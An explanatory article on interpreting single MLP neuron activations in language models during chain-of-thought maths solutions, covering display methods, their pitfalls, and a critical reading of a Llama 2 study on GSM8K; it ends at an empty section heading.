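# Interpreting single-neuron activations during step-by-step mathematical reasoning in language models

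## What is a neuron in a language model, and what is its activation?

A large language model is a program that writes text by repeatedly predicting the next piece of text. Each prediction is a long series of calculations, and anyone who has the model's files can run them and read the intermediate numbers. Some of these numbers belong to units called neurons, by loose analogy with brain cells. A neuron's number at a given point in the text is its activation. As a model writes out the solution to a maths problem, each neuron takes a new activation at every word and symbol. Researchers in interpretability, the study of what happens inside such models, record these activations and plot them along the text. They can then ask whether any single neuron follows the logical steps of the solution or marks the errors in it. The answer depends on what the activation does inside the model and how much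 of the text the model had read when it computed that activation.

### Tokens, layers and the residual stream

The model processes text as tokens, each of which may be a word, part of a word, a group of digits or a single symbol. "21 - 15 = 6" is about five tokens, or more in models that split numbers into single digits. For each token, the model starts with a vector, a list of numbers learned in training. In the smallest version of GPT-2, which OpenAI released in 2019, this list has 768 entries.

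This vector then passes through a stack of layers, each with two parts. The attention block brings in information from earlier tokens. The MLP block (short for "multilayer perceptron", and called the feed-forward layer in many papers) processes each token position separately. Each block adds its output to the vector. *Language Model Circuits Are Sparse in the Neuron Basis* (Arora, Wu and colleagues, 2026) defines the residual stream as this running sum.

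After the last layer, the model takes the dot product of the residual stream with each vector in another table, the output embeddings, which has one vector for every token in the vocabulary. A dot product multiplies two lists of numbers entry by entry and adds up the products. Each token's dot product is its score, called a logit, and the token's probability is proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$. The software uses these probabilities to pick one token, appends it to the text, and runs the computation again for the next position.

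### The MLP block as a sum over neurons

Neurons are the hidden units of the MLP blocks. Geva, Caciularu and colleagues (2022), in *Transformer Feed-Forward Layers Build Predictions by Promoting Concepts in the Vocabulary Space*, write the output of one block as a sum with one term per neuron:

$$\mathrm{MLP}(\mathbf{x}) = \sum_i m_i \mathbf{v}_i$$

Here $\mathbf{x}$ is the residual stream at one token position, $m_i$ is the activation of neuron $i$, and $\mathbf{v}_i$ is that neuron's value vector. The value vector is fixed after training, so only the activation changes from token to token. In the models that Geva and colleagues studied, $m_i = f(\mathbf{x} \cdot \mathbf{k}_i)$, where $\mathbf{k}_i$ is the neuron's input direction and $f$ is a simple function. The dot product measures how far the residual stream points along $\mathbf{k}_i$.

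The smallest GPT-2 has 12 layers of 3,072 neurons each, or 36,864 in all. Researchers name a neuron by its layer and its index within that layer. In *An Investigation of Neuron Activation as a Unified Lens...*, Rai and Yao (2024) write L21N7027 for neuron 7027 in layer 21 of Llama 2 7B, an open model from Meta with 7 billion parameters.

The activations of an MLP block are the numbers $m_i$, which are distinct from the block's output. To compute the output, the model multiplies each $m_i$ by its value vector and adds up the results, so each entry of the output mixes contributions from every neuron in the block. Arora and colleagues give a reason to prefer the activations as units of study: the model applies its nonlinear function to each of them separately, which encourages meaningful quantities to line up with individual neurons. The model does nothing comparable to the entries of the output.

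A value vector is in the same space as the residual stream, so we can also take its dot product with each token's output embedding. This operation, called the vocabulary projection, gives every token a fixed score for that neuron, and a positive activation makes the highest-scoring tokens more likely. For one GPT-2 neuron, the top tokens include "kg", "percent", "yards", "pounds" and "hours". Many lists are less clear. Geva and colleagues had graduate students look for patterns in the top 30 tokens of 120 GPT-2 value vectors, and the students could fit about 37% of the tokens to some concept, compared with 16% for random vectors. L27N10751 in Llama 2 has both plus and minus signs near the top of its list, which makes it a mild case of a polysemantic neuron, one that responds to several different things.

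Suppose a neuron's value vector scores 0.4 with the token "+", and the neuron's activation at some position is 2.5. The neuron then adds 2.5 × 0.4 = 1.0 to the logit of "+". Because probability is proportional to $e^{\text{logit}}$, this multiplies the odds of "+" by $e^{1.0}$, about 2.7, against any token whose logit the neuron doesn't change. If "+" would otherwise have had a 20% chance, or odds of 1 to 4, and the neuron changed no other logit, the chance of "+" would rise to about 40%. Real value vectors have some score with every token. Against a rival token that scores 0.1 with the same neuron, "+" gains only 2.5 × 0.3 = 0.75, which multiplies its odds by about 2.1.

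This calculation covers only the neuron's direct effect. Later layers take the altered residual stream as input and may amplify or cancel the change. The calculation also leaves out layer normalization, which many models use to rescale the vector between blocks. Geva and colleagues omit it from their derivation too, but report that their findings held when they put it back. A neuron's activation alone doesn't show how much the neuron matters, because a neuron with a long value vector can move the residual stream further at an activation of 1 than a neuron with a shorter one does at 5. Geva and colleagues therefore rank neurons by the size of the activation multiplied by the length of the value vector.

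### Why an activation can be negative

In older transformers, $f$ was usually ReLU, which replaces every negative number with zero. Such a neuron is off when its activation is zero and on to some degree when it is positive, so its trace never goes below zero. Most models in current neuron studies don't use ReLU. Shazeer (2020), in *GLU Variants Improve Transformer*, proposed a family of gated designs, including SwiGLU, and found that they predicted text somewhat better than ReLU with the same amount of computation, though he had no explanation for the improvement. PaLM, LLaMA and Qwen all adopted SwiGLU, according to *Is SwiGLU's Open Positive Tail Necessary?* (2026).

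A SwiGLU neuron has two input directions where the older kind has one. Gerstner and Schütze (2025), in *Understanding Gated Neurons in Transformers from Their Input-Output Functionality*, set out the single-neuron version:

$$m = \mathrm{Swish}(x_{\text{gate}}) \cdot x_{\text{in}}, \qquad \mathrm{Swish}(z) = \frac{z}{1+e^{-z}}$$

Both $x_{\text{gate}}$ and $x_{\text{in}}$ are dot products of the (normalized) residual stream with the neuron's weight vectors. Swish returns nearly $z$ when $z$ is large and positive, and nearly zero when $z$ is large and negative. With a gate value of 3, Swish gives about 2.86, so the activation is about 5.7 if $x_{\text{in}}$ is 2 and about −5.7 if $x_{\text{in}}$ is −2. When the activation is negative, the model subtracts a multiple of the value vector from the residual stream instead of adding one, so an activation of −2.5 in the earlier example would cut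 the odds of "+" by the same factor of 2.7. Swish also dips slightly below zero for small negative inputs. A gate value of −1 gives about −0.27, which produces a weak activation with the opposite sign to $x_{\text{in}}$.

So a deep trough in a SwiGLU neuron's trace can be as strong an activation as a peak. Interpreting its sign also requires the neuron's value vector, which is its output weights. Gerstner and Schütze point out that flipping the signs of both a neuron's linear input weights and its output weights turns every peak in its trace into a trough but leaves the model's behavior unchanged. A negative activation alone therefore doesn't show that the neuron is "switched off" or "disapproving".

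### Worked solutions and the problems behind them

A chain of thought is the step-by-step working that a model writes before its final answer. *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) showed that large models solve many more word problems if the prompt contains a few examples with the working written out. In one problem, a cafeteria has 23 apples, uses 20 for lunch and buys 6 more. When asked for only the answer, the model gave 27. With worked examples in the prompt, it wrote 23 - 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9.

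The neuron studies repeatedly use problems from GSM8K, MATH and AIME. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced GSM8K, a set of about 8,500 school word problems that take two to eight steps of basic arithmetic. In a typical problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and shares them equally among 16 people, so each person eats 6. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) introduced MATH, a harder set of 12,500 problems from American high-school competitions. They cover seven subjects, from prealgebra to precalculus, at five levels of difficulty, and each comes with a full solution. AIME, the American Invitational Mathematics Examination, is a yearly contest for strong students set by the Mathematical Association of America. Students have three hours to solve 15 questions,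 and every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999.

Leading models now largely solve all three benchmarks. Skuse, in *Why We Are Running Out of Mathematics-Based AI Reasoning Benchmarks*, describes how GSM8K and MATH became too easy for leading models, and Stanford HAI's *AI Index Report 2026* reports that models are at or near the human baseline on AIME. But the developers of these models keep the weights private, so outsiders cannot read the activations. The neuron studies therefore use smaller models with open weights, some of which are poor at the task. For example, the Llama 2 model in Rai and Yao's study solved 16.83% of the GSM8K test problems with the study's standard chain-of-thought prompt.

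In this literature, a "correct solution" is normally one whose final answer is right. Cobbe and colleagues, who labelled solutions this way, acknowledge that flawed reasoning sometimes reaches the right answer. Wei and colleagues read 50 solutions with right answers from LaMDA 137B, a Google model, and found two that had got there by coincidence. They also read 50 solutions with wrong answers and found that 46% were almost correct, with a calculation error or one missing step. Most of the text in an "incorrect" solution may therefore be sound, so a difference in a neuron's activation between the two groups does not show that the neuron responds to bad steps.

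### What the activation at each token can depend on

A model's attention covers only the current token and those before it, so an activation at one position can't depend on any later token. In "21 - 15 = 6 trees", from one of Rai and Yao's prompts, an activation at the equals sign can't depend on whether the model next writes the correct 6 or a mistaken 1.

| Position | Text read so far | What the activation there can reflect |
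|---|---|---|
| "15" | 21 - 15 | both numbers and the minus sign |
| "=" | 21 - 15 = | the whole left-hand side, and the model's work on the answer |
| "6" or "1" | 21 - 15 = 6, or 21 - 15 = 1 | the digit, and whether it fits the sum |
| "trees" | 21 - 15 = 6 trees, or 21 - 15 = 1 trees | all of the above |

The row for "=" is easy to misread. The model computes its activations at "=" to produce probabilities for the next token, and the software picks a digit only afterward. If that pick involves chance, the same activations at "=" can lead to 6 on one run and 1 on the next. A spike at "=" therefore cannot be a response to the wrong digit that follows, even if the two are side by side on the plot. Only activations at the digit itself or later can be a response to it. The spike at "=" could still help to forecast the error, because it might be part of the faulty calculation that made 1 likely,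 or it might accompany an uncertain prediction.

Researchers obtain such traces either by recording while the model writes its own solution or by recording while it reads a prepared one. Rai and Yao call these generation steps and encoding steps. The model does the same computation in both cases, so if it reads text it wrote earlier, the activations are the same apart from rounding. A prepared solution lets the researcher change one thing at a time. Rai and Yao swapped 6 for 1 in "21 - 15 = 6" and, because the other input tokens were identical, compared which neurons were active at the altered number. However, the model might never have written "21 - 15 = 1" itself, so a neuron that responds to the 1 may be responding to an improbable token, whether or not the arithmetic is correct. A model's own mistakes avoid this problem, but they tend to occur in harder exercises, with different words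 and longer working, and any of those differences can show up in a trace.

### Symbols, steps and errors

People who look at a trace and say that a neuron "tracks the reasoning" may mean any of three things, each of which requires different evidence.

The weakest claim is that the neuron's activation peaks at a particular symbol or word, such as "=" or "therefore". Plotting the activation over enough varied text can show fairly well whether this is true.

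Saying that a neuron follows a logical step is a stronger claim than saying it responds to a symbol. A neuron for subtraction should respond both when the solution subtracts 15 from 21 in symbols and when it says that she gave 15 away and had 6 left. It should not respond to the hyphen in "twenty-one" or "x-axis". Written maths uses the same few symbols at the same kinds of step, so on most solutions a neuron that responds only to the symbols will look as though it follows the steps. Rai and Yao warn that an activation in their own results may indicate only that a concept has appeared in the text, and that prompting a model to write reasoning words without any actual reasoning could produce the same activation.

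The claim that a neuron marks errors needs the most evidence, because whether a token is wrong depends on what came before it. A neuron with higher activation at the 1 in "21 - 15 = 1" than at the 6 in "21 - 15 = 6" could be responding to the error, but it could equally be responding to the digit 1. Changing the sum to "21 - 20" makes 1 the right answer and 6 a wrong one, so an error neuron should now have higher activation at the 6. Even a neuron with higher activation at the wrong answer in both cases might respond to any surprising token, including a misspelt name. These comparisons also don't show whether the model uses the neuron. Testing that requires experiments that remove the neuron's contribution (ablation) or change it (steering) while the model runs.

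## How are a neuron's activations displayed across a worked solution?

The simplest way to display a neuron's activations across a solution is an activation trace. This is a line graph with the solution's tokens in order along the horizontal axis and the neuron's activation at each token on the vertical axis.

The table below gives invented activations for one neuron over the solution "21 - 15 = 6. 6 / 2 = 3." A plain trace would plot the "Raw" column. The columns to its right show the same data processed in three different ways.

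| Position | Token | Raw | Squeezed by tanh | Negatives dropped, scaled to 0–10 | Three-token average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 21 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.45 |
| 2 | - | 0.6 | 0.54 | 2 | 0.30 |
| 3 | 15 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 1.20 |
| 4 | = | 3.0 | 1.00 | 10 | 0.80 |
| 5 | 6 | −0.6 | −0.54 | 0 | 0.90 |
| 6 | . | 0.3 | 0.29 | 1 | −0.10 |
| 7 | 6 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0 | −0.70 |
| 8 | / | −2.4 | −0.98 | 0 | −0.70 |
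| 9 | 2 | 0.3 | 0.29 | 1 | −0.20 |
| 10 | = | 1.5 | 0.91 | 5 | 0.60 |
| 11 | 3 | 0.0 | 0.00 | 0 | 0.60 |
| 12 | . | 0.3 | 0.29 | 1 | 0.15 |

The raw trace has a peak at each equals sign and a deep trough at the division sign. It leaves out the neuron's value vector, so it doesn't show which tokens a peak makes more likely or by how much. It also leaves out every other neuron, so the reader can't tell whether thousands of others have the same peaks.

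For Llama 2 7B, Rai and Yao picked one solution at random, divided its text into sentence openings, equations, numbers and everything else, and plotted the activations of groups of neurons along it. A horizontal dotted line marks the average activation of randomly sampled neurons, so a reader can see when the chosen neurons rise above it. But because the line is flat, it can't show whether the random neurons also become more active inside equations. Plotting the random neurons' activations over the same tokens would show this.

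### Colored text

Software can shade each token according to the neuron's activation there, instead of plotting the activations as a line. Shading keeps the words readable, which helps in a long solution, but people judge shades less accurately than the heights of a line.

Before transformers, Karpathy, Johnson and Li (2015) used this method in *Visualizing and Understanding Recurrent Networks* to study recurrent networks, which read text in sequence and carry a memory forward. They trained character-level networks on *War and Peace* and the Linux source code. One memory cell started high on each new line and fell slowly until the line ended. Others switched on inside quotation marks, or inside the brackets after "if" in the code. A memory cell keeps its value from one character to the next unless the network changes it, so long, even stretches of color are unsurprising. A transformer neuron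 has no such memory. The model computes its activation afresh at each token, and nothing in the design makes it change smoothly from one token to the next.

Karpathy and colleagues passed each cell's value through the function tanh, which squeezes any number into the range from −1 (red) to +1 (blue). In the table, the first equals sign has twice the activation of the second, but after tanh their values are 1.00 and 0.91, which appear as nearly the same shade.

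The best-known single unit from this period is the "sentiment neuron". Radford, Jozefowicz and Sutskever (2017), in *Learning to Generate Reviews and Discovering Sentiment*, trained a recurrent network with 4,096 units on 82 million Amazon product reviews and found one unit whose value tracked whether a review was favorable. Their figure colors the text of six reviews by the unit's value, with praise in green and complaints in red. They chose these reviews at random from a set of 100 "high contrast" reviews, so the figure gives little evidence of how the unit responds to lukewarm ones.

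Their better evidence is a histogram of the unit's final value over IMDB film reviews, which has two well-separated humps, one for positive reviews and one for negative. A threshold on this value alone classified 92.30% of the test reviews correctly, against 92.88% for a classifier that used all 4,096 units. A maths neuron's activations could be plotted in the same way, with, for example, one curve for equals signs and another for everywhere else.

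### How the settings change the picture

The range chosen for the color scale changes how a neuron's activations look. If the scale for the invented neuron runs from −3 to 3, the equals signs and the division sign stand out. If it runs from −0.3 to 0.3, nine of the twelve tokens have the strongest color and the neuron seems to respond to almost everything. If the scale is widened to fit another neuron in the same figure that reaches 30, all twelve tokens look nearly blank.

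Dropping the negative values removes the trough at "/", which has the second-largest magnitude of any activation in the solution, and makes the neuron look as if it responds only to equals signs. In a gated neuron, that trough may matter as much as the peaks.

Scaling each neuron's activations to their own maximum hides their absolute size. A neuron with activations a hundredth as large would produce the same 0–10 column, even if its effect on the output were negligible. Scaling separately within each solution is riskier, because every solution then contains a 10, including those on which the neuron barely activates.

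Smoothing can move a peak to a different token. The three-token average, which includes the tokens just before and after, peaks at "15" instead of "=". The neuron therefore appears to respond to the equals sign before the model has read it, which is impossible. On a plot of a faulty solution, this could make a response to an error look like a prediction of it. Averaging each activation with the two before it avoids the problem. The peak then stays at "=", though the averages at the next two tokens are also raised.

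### Many neurons, or many solutions

A neuron-by-token matrix stacks many traces into one image, with a row for each neuron, a column for each token and color showing the activation. (The heat maps in studies of arithmetic look similar, but their axes are the two numbers being added.) Llama 3.1 8B has 458,752 neurons, so a 300-token solution produces about 138 million activations, many times the number of pixels on a large screen. The researcher therefore has to choose which neurons to include and how to order them.

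Scaling each neuron's row to its own maximum and sorting the rows by where their peaks fall produces a diagonal band across the matrix, even if the activations are random noise. On a worked solution, this band could easily be mistaken for neurons becoming active one after another, step by step. Researchers can avoid this by fixing the row order using one set of solutions and then plotting a different set, but this works only if the solutions match step for step.

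Some studies show only whether a neuron is activated at each token, not how strongly. Rai and Yao count a neuron as activated at a token if its activation is among the ten largest in its layer. They chose this rule because a sensible threshold might differ between layers, or even between neurons. However, a neuron whose activation stays the same can stop counting as activated if others in its layer rise. The rule also excludes gated neurons with strongly negative activations.

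Averaging over many solutions reduces the influence of any one of them, but solutions differ in length, so the researcher must decide which tokens to line up. A second, longer version of the invented solution has 18 tokens: "21 - 15 = 6. So she has 6 left. 6 / 2 = 3." If the neuron's activations are the same as before on the shared tokens and zero on the six extra ones, the activation at the first equals sign (3.0) is twice that at the second (1.5) in both versions.

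| How the two solutions are lined up | Average at the first "=" | Average at the second "=" | Apparent ratio |
|---|---|---|---|
| By token number, cut to 12 tokens | 3.0 | 0.75 | 4 to 1 |
| By relative position, in ten equal bins | 1.6 | 1.2 | 1.3 to 1 |
| By the symbol itself | 3.0 | 1.5 | 2 to 1 |

Aligning the solutions by token number pairs the second "=" of the short solution with the "6" in "So she has 6 left", and cutting both to 12 tokens discards the longer solution's second equation. As a result, the neuron's activation seems to fade as the solution goes on. Aligning by relative position shrinks the first peak, because the first equals sign is 33% of the way through the short solution but 22% through the long one, so the two fall into different bins. The second equals signs, at 83% and 89%, share a bin. Only the last method recovers the true ratio, and it requires the researcher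 to decide in advance which symbols or steps correspond. These distortions matter when comparing right and wrong solutions, which often differ in length.

An average can also run over all tokens at once. Rai and Yao did this for 113 neurons they had linked to concepts such as addition and logical connection. They tried four wordings of the prompt, whose accuracy on GSM8K ranged from 4.47% to 11.06%, and found that the neurons' average activation was higher for the more accurate prompts. The number of reasoning words in the model's output had no such relationship with accuracy. The result is suggestive, but it has only four data points. It also doesn't show where in a solution the neurons were active, or whether they were more active in correct solutions.

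### Top-activating examples

The displays described so far start from a solution. Another approach is to start from a neuron, run the model over a large body of text, and list the passages where the neuron's activation is highest. Neuroscope, a website that Neel Nanda launched in 2022, has such lists for every neuron in a range of models.

*Exploring Llama 3 8B MLP Neurons* describes a run over 4 million passages that kept the top 32 for each neuron, or one passage in 125,000, ranked only by the activation at each passage's 96th token. Such a list can suggest what activates a neuron most strongly, but it omits the moderate activations that make up most of a trace, and a list drawn from a different dataset may suggest a different concept. Leavitt and Morcos (2020), in *Towards falsifiable interpretability research*, warn that such displays encourage people to assume that the examples represent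 the neuron's general behavior.

A list of a neuron's strongest activations can be badly misleading. *GLUScope* (Gerstner and Schütze, 2026) gives the example of neuron 31.9634 in the last layer of OLMo 7B, an open model whose training data are also public. The neuron activates most strongly at "door", where the next word is "often", and second most strongly at the end of "volcanoes", where the next word is "body". Yet the top tokens in its vocabulary projection are "again" and a few similar ones, which would suggest that it activates most strongly just before "again". Gerstner and Schütze found no pattern in the strongest activations.

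A list of a neuron's largest positive activations can miss patterns in its weaker ones. A gated neuron multiplies two numbers, which can have four combinations of signs. In one such neuron, both numbers were negative at 17.34% of tokens, and the strongest of these cases often came where "again" was a likely next word, as after "once". Two negatives make a positive activation, but usually a weak one, because Swish never goes below about −0.28, so the list leaves these cases out. The GLUScope website lists 16 examples for each combination separately. OpenAI's Transformer Debugger instead samples from several ranges of activations, such as the top 0.1% and the bottom 50%.

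The vocabulary projection of neuron 31.9634 is the same for every solution, so it doesn't show when the neuron is active or with which sign. The neuron's activation was negative at 67.7% of tokens, which pushes "again" down. Someone who had read only the projection would have concluded that the neuron usually promotes "again".

### Word clouds of maths neurons

A word cloud shows words at sizes that reflect how often they occur. To make one for a neuron, Cui, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Do LLMs and VLMs Share Neurons for Inference?*, multiplied the neuron's activation by a constant while the model wrote, then counted the tokens in its output. Readers may mistakenly assume that the words come from the neuron's top-activating examples. In Qwen2.5-Math-7B, one neuron's cloud is full of numbers and other tokens from algebra and arithmetic, while another's includes "cube", "square" and "round".

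These clouds show what the model outputs when someone turns the unit up, whereas a trace shows when the unit is active on its own. Cui and colleagues say the first unit "activates on" algebra and arithmetic tokens, but their method doesn't measure activation. They also use "neuron" more broadly than usual, to include rows and columns of the attention matrices, where most of the units they studied are.

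Another difficulty with the counts is that the text-only prompts were GSM8K problems, and a model answering those writes many numbers whichever unit is amplified. The formula for the clouds counts tokens in the amplified runs without subtracting how often the same tokens appear in ordinary runs. Cui and colleagues had GPT-4o judge each unit's ten most frequent tokens, and on that basis report that 96.3% of the selected units in Qwen2.5-Math-7B are maths-related. This figure is hard to interpret without the rate for randomly chosen units, amplified in the same way on the same problems.

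### Descriptions written by another model

People can't read examples for hundreds of thousands of neurons, so researchers have used language models to do it. In *Language models can explain neurons in language models*, Bills, Cammarata and colleagues (2023) had GPT-4 read passages marked with a neuron's activations and write a short description of what the neuron responds to, for all 307,200 neurons in the largest GPT-2. To score a description, they had a model predict the neuron's activations from the description alone and compared the predictions with the real activations. According to OpenAI's summary, the vast majority of descriptions scored poorly. Just over 1,000, or about one in 300, scored 0.8 or higher, and most of those neurons were "not very interesting".

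In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, from the research organization Transluce, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) improved the method and applied it to every neuron in Llama 3.1 8B Instruct. They collected the passages with the most positive and most negative activations separately because the model's neurons are gated. For one neuron, the most positive passages mention the "eastern sierra" and the "east coast", while the most negative mention places around Puget Sound, in the Pacific Northwest. The positive passages alone would not have shown that the neuron related to both coasts.

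For each set of passages, a describing model receives 10 to 20 of them with the most active tokens highlighted and generates 25 descriptions. A second model, the simulator, then receives new passages and one of the descriptions, and predicts the activation at each token as a whole number from 0 to 10. The description's score is the correlation between these predictions and the actual activations, and the system keeps the highest-scoring description. For one neuron, an early version of the system generated both "mentions of stability, reliability", which scored 0.08, and a list of word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB", which scored 0.86. Both are plausible at a glance because "stable" contains "stab".

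On 100 randomly chosen neurons, the automatic descriptions scored 0.61 on average and a human expert's scored 0.55. When a different model predicted the activations, the averages fell to 0.38 and 0.34, so a score depends on the model making the predictions as well as on the description. Of the 25 passages in each test, 20 were chosen because the neuron was most active on them, and only five were random. Choi and colleagues acknowledge that the descriptions may therefore not fit a neuron's weaker activations.

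The passages were also usually too short to hold a GSM8K question and its solution, since each had at most 65 tokens of text after a fixed 30-token header. If a neuron responded to a conflict between the current line and one much earlier in the working, these passages would rarely contain both lines.

Neuronpedia, a public website for browsing the units inside open models, hosts descriptions from several such methods. In May 2025, it changed one of them to also show the describing model the unit's vocabulary projection and ask for shorter answers. Its descriptions of units in the small model Gemma 2 2B include "Mathematical notation", "unclear" and "gibberish/randomness". Another unit is described as "code", although the snippet beside that description is about scientists and a discovery in Southeast Asia.

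Different methods can also disagree about the same unit. Neuronpedia's entry for unit 29679 at layer 11 of Llama 3.1 8B Instruct has two automatic descriptions. Gemini 2.0 Flash described the unit as "math problems", while o4-mini wrote more specifically that it fires on the prompt words "Let's think step by step". o4-mini also called the unit "this neuron", but the entry's settings show that it is a sparse autoencoder feature. A sparse autoencoder is a separate network that learns a set of directions, each meant to stand for one concept, and rebuilds a model's internal state by combining a few of them at a time. This one learned 131,072 directions from the residual stream at that layer. The feature is active on 0.019% of tokens, or about one in 5,300.

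Both descriptions could fit the same top examples, because people often put that phrase straight after a maths problem. The tokens that the feature promotes, which include "generate", "_CHAT" and "credibility", don't show which description is right. A better test would record the feature's activations on maths problems without the phrase, and on the phrase after a question about something else, such as planning a trip. If o4-mini's description is right, the feature responds to a request for step-by-step reasoning, which comes before the model has written any steps.

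## Do any neurons follow the steps of a solution, or only its words and symbols?

Rai and Yao made one of the first attempts to find neurons linked to reasoning in a model that solves word problems. The 113 neurons they found in Llama 2 7B promote words and symbols such as "so", "therefore" and "+", and are active around them. These neurons could be following the steps of a solution or, more simply, its vocabulary. The counts in the study mostly support the simpler explanation.

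### How Rai and Yao found their neurons

The search began with 20 randomly chosen problems from the GSM8K test set. While Llama 2 7B wrote its solutions, the software recorded the most active neurons in each layer at every token, which produced a large pool of candidates.

To sort the candidate neurons, Rai and Yao chose seven concepts and wrote a short list of "seed" tokens for each. The list for logical connectors was "first", "so", "meaning", "therefore", "then", "next" and "hence". A neuron passed if at least two of a concept's seeds were among the 20 tokens that its value vector promotes most. Rai and Yao then gave GPT-4 the neuron's top tokens, without the seed list, and asked whether the neuron promoted the concept. This took about 1,300 queries. They checked the results by hand and had no objections.

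| Concept | Neurons | Example, with some of the tokens it promotes |
|---|---|---|
| Logical connectors | 65 | L11N3000: "therefore", "accordingly", "donc" |
| Addition | 18 | L12N4814: "added", "addition", "add" |
| Calculation | 14 | L11N815: "equation", "formula", "diagram" |
| Equals | 6 | L14N7597: "identical", "difference", "equal" |
| Multiplication | 5 | L16N10193: "multip", "double", "multiply" |
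| Subtraction | 2 | L19N7900: "-=", "-", "minus" |
| Division | 2 | L20N10457: "divided", "division", "÷" |

(These add up to 112, one short of the stated total.)

More than half of the neurons are connectors, and only 27 belong to the four arithmetic operations. The labels come only from the vocabulary projection, so they describe what a neuron makes the model more likely to write. An "addition neuron" promotes words and symbols for addition, but it may or may not be active when the solution adds two numbers.

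The search could also miss neurons that detect a symbol. Voita, Ferrando and Nalmpantis (2023), in *Neurons in Large Language Models*, studied OPT, a family of open models from Meta with 125 million to 66 billion parameters. The largest has 5,351 neurons that each respond almost only to a few tokens, usually forms of one word. One responds to "school", "School" and "schools". Its value vector promotes "girl", "boy" and "district" but suppresses "school". Over 80% of these token-detecting neurons suppress the tokens that activate them. If Llama 2 has a neuron like this for "=", its top promoted tokens might not include "=".

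### Where the neurons were active

In the solution that Rai and Yao plotted, the connector neurons were most active at the beginnings of sentences and the arithmetic neurons inside equations. Rai and Yao take this as a sign that different neurons have specific roles in reasoning.

The wording of the prompt offers a plainer explanation. The prompt contains eight solved problems for the model to imitate. Of the 29 sentences that come before the final-answer lines in these solutions, 28 open with "First", "Then" or "So", which are all seed tokens for the connector group. Rai and Yao print two solutions to new problems in which the model, given a variant of this prompt, copies this pattern and opens every sentence before the answer line with one of the three words. A neuron that promotes "So" would naturally be active where the model is about to write "So".

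Some of the words labeled "logical connectors" also often don't connect logical steps. In the solved problems, "Then" usually introduces the next event in a story, as in "Then they ate 35 chocolates," rather than a conclusion. One could test whether the connector neurons distinguish these uses by comparing their activations on sentences that draw a conclusion and sentences that only continue the story, all starting with the same word.

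Rai and Yao also noticed that a neuron, once active, tends to stay active for a few more tokens. They suggest that it has a lasting influence on the nearby text. But the model computes the activation afresh at each token, so the neuron may stay active because the nearby tokens are alike. For example, Llama 2 splits numbers into single digits, so "32 + 42 = 74" becomes a run of similar tokens. The activation of a neuron that responds to equations would plateau across that run even if nothing carried over from one token to the next.

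### What happens when the prompt changes

A more informative part of the study compares seven versions of the prompt. Rai and Yao counted how often the 113 neurons were among the ten most active in their layer while the model read each version. They print the prompts in full, so readers can count the equations in the worked solutions and compare those counts with the neurons' activity.

| Prompt | Equations in the worked solutions | Addition neurons | Subtraction neurons | Multiplication neurons | All 113 | Accuracy |
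|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Standard | 4 additions, 6 subtractions, 2 multiplications | 599 | 87 | 98 | 1,119 | 16.83% |
| Wrong results | same operations | 601 | 97 | 103 | 1,139 | 16.45% |
| Names as results | same operations | 543 | 92 | 97 | 1,087 | 7.58% |
| Equations without text | 3 additions, 6 subtractions, 2 multiplications | 450 | 86 | 73 | 783 | 13.41% |
| Text without equations | none | 449 | 41 | 67 | 842 | 12.58% |
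| Addition only | 14 additions | 651 | 97 | 173 | 1,350 | 13.26% |
| Multiplication only | 19 multiplications | 322 | 97 | 229 | 1,051 | 13.13% |

The clearest case is the two subtraction neurons, which seem to respond to equations in general, whatever the operation. They were active 87 times on the standard prompt, which has six subtractions, and 97 times on each of the two prompts that have none. Their average activation was also higher on the addition-only prompt (2.62) than on the standard one (2.38). Removing the equations cut the number of activations by more than half, while removing the surrounding text left it almost unchanged.

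The addition neurons depend even less on additions. Raising the number of additions from 4 to 14 increased their activations by only 9%, and they were active 322 times on a prompt whose worked solutions contain no addition. When Rai and Yao removed every equation, three-quarters of the activity remained. They suggest that the model recognizes the need for arithmetic even without symbols. This may be true of some of the neurons, since the problems describe additions in words, as in "2 more cars arrive". But one of them, L21N7027, promotes "and" and "&" as well as "+", so it may also respond to phrases such as "his mom and dad", which involve no addition. Activations were counted over the whole prompt, so the counts can't distinguish between these explanations.

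The multiplication neurons fit their name better. Their count rose from 98 to 229 when the number of multiplications went from 2 to 19. It also rose to 173 on the addition-only prompt, but their average activation was lower there.

The activation totals aren't adjusted for prompt length, and longer prompts have more tokens at which a neuron can be active, so small differences between prompts mean little. Length could explain the difference between 97 and 87 activations, but it doesn't explain why subtraction neurons are active in so many places where the solution involves no subtraction.

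In the "wrong results" prompt, all 12 equations are false. One solution goes from "32 + 42 = 12" to "12 - 35 = 45". Neither the neurons' total activity (1,139 against 1,119) nor the model's accuracy on new problems changed much. This is good evidence that the activity of the group as a whole doesn't depend on whether a calculation is right. It is weaker evidence that the neurons don't follow steps, because a solution that subtracts wrongly still contains a subtraction step.

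Rai and Yao compared all the neurons active at the altered results, including those outside their 113. On average, 63.05% were the same at a wrong number as at the right one, compared with 14.91% when a name such as "Dawson" replaced the number. Rai and Yao connect the lower overlap with the names prompt's much lower accuracy. But a surname and a digit are very different tokens and would probably activate different neurons in any text, so the low overlap may have nothing to do with reasoning.

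### More activity does not mean better reasoning

Rai and Yao found that prompts producing more accurate answers also had higher average activation, but they compared only four short prompts, none with worked examples. Even if ranking the four by accuracy and by activation gave the same order, that would happen by chance one time in 24.

The pattern doesn't hold across the seven longer prompts. The addition-only prompt produced the most activity, yet the model solved fewer problems with it than with the standard prompt. With names as results, activity fell by 3% and accuracy by more than half. Across all seven, the correlation between the activation count and accuracy is about 0.12, where 0 would mean no linear relationship. The seven-prompt table doesn't refute the four-prompt result, because it counts activations while the model reads, whereas the four-prompt result averages them while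 the model writes. But it gives little reason to expect the four-prompt result to hold more widely.

Rai and Yao conclude that the activity is necessary for reasoning but not sufficient, which fits their warning that reasoning words alone could "fake" it. Overall activity can also be slightly lower when a model works step by step. On AQuA, a set of algebra word problems, *How Chain-of-Thought Works?* (2025) reports an average of about 790,000 activated neurons with chain-of-thought prompts and 820,000 with standard ones. A rise in a neuron's trace is therefore not by itself a sign of more reasoning.

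### Did damaging the neurons damage the reasoning?

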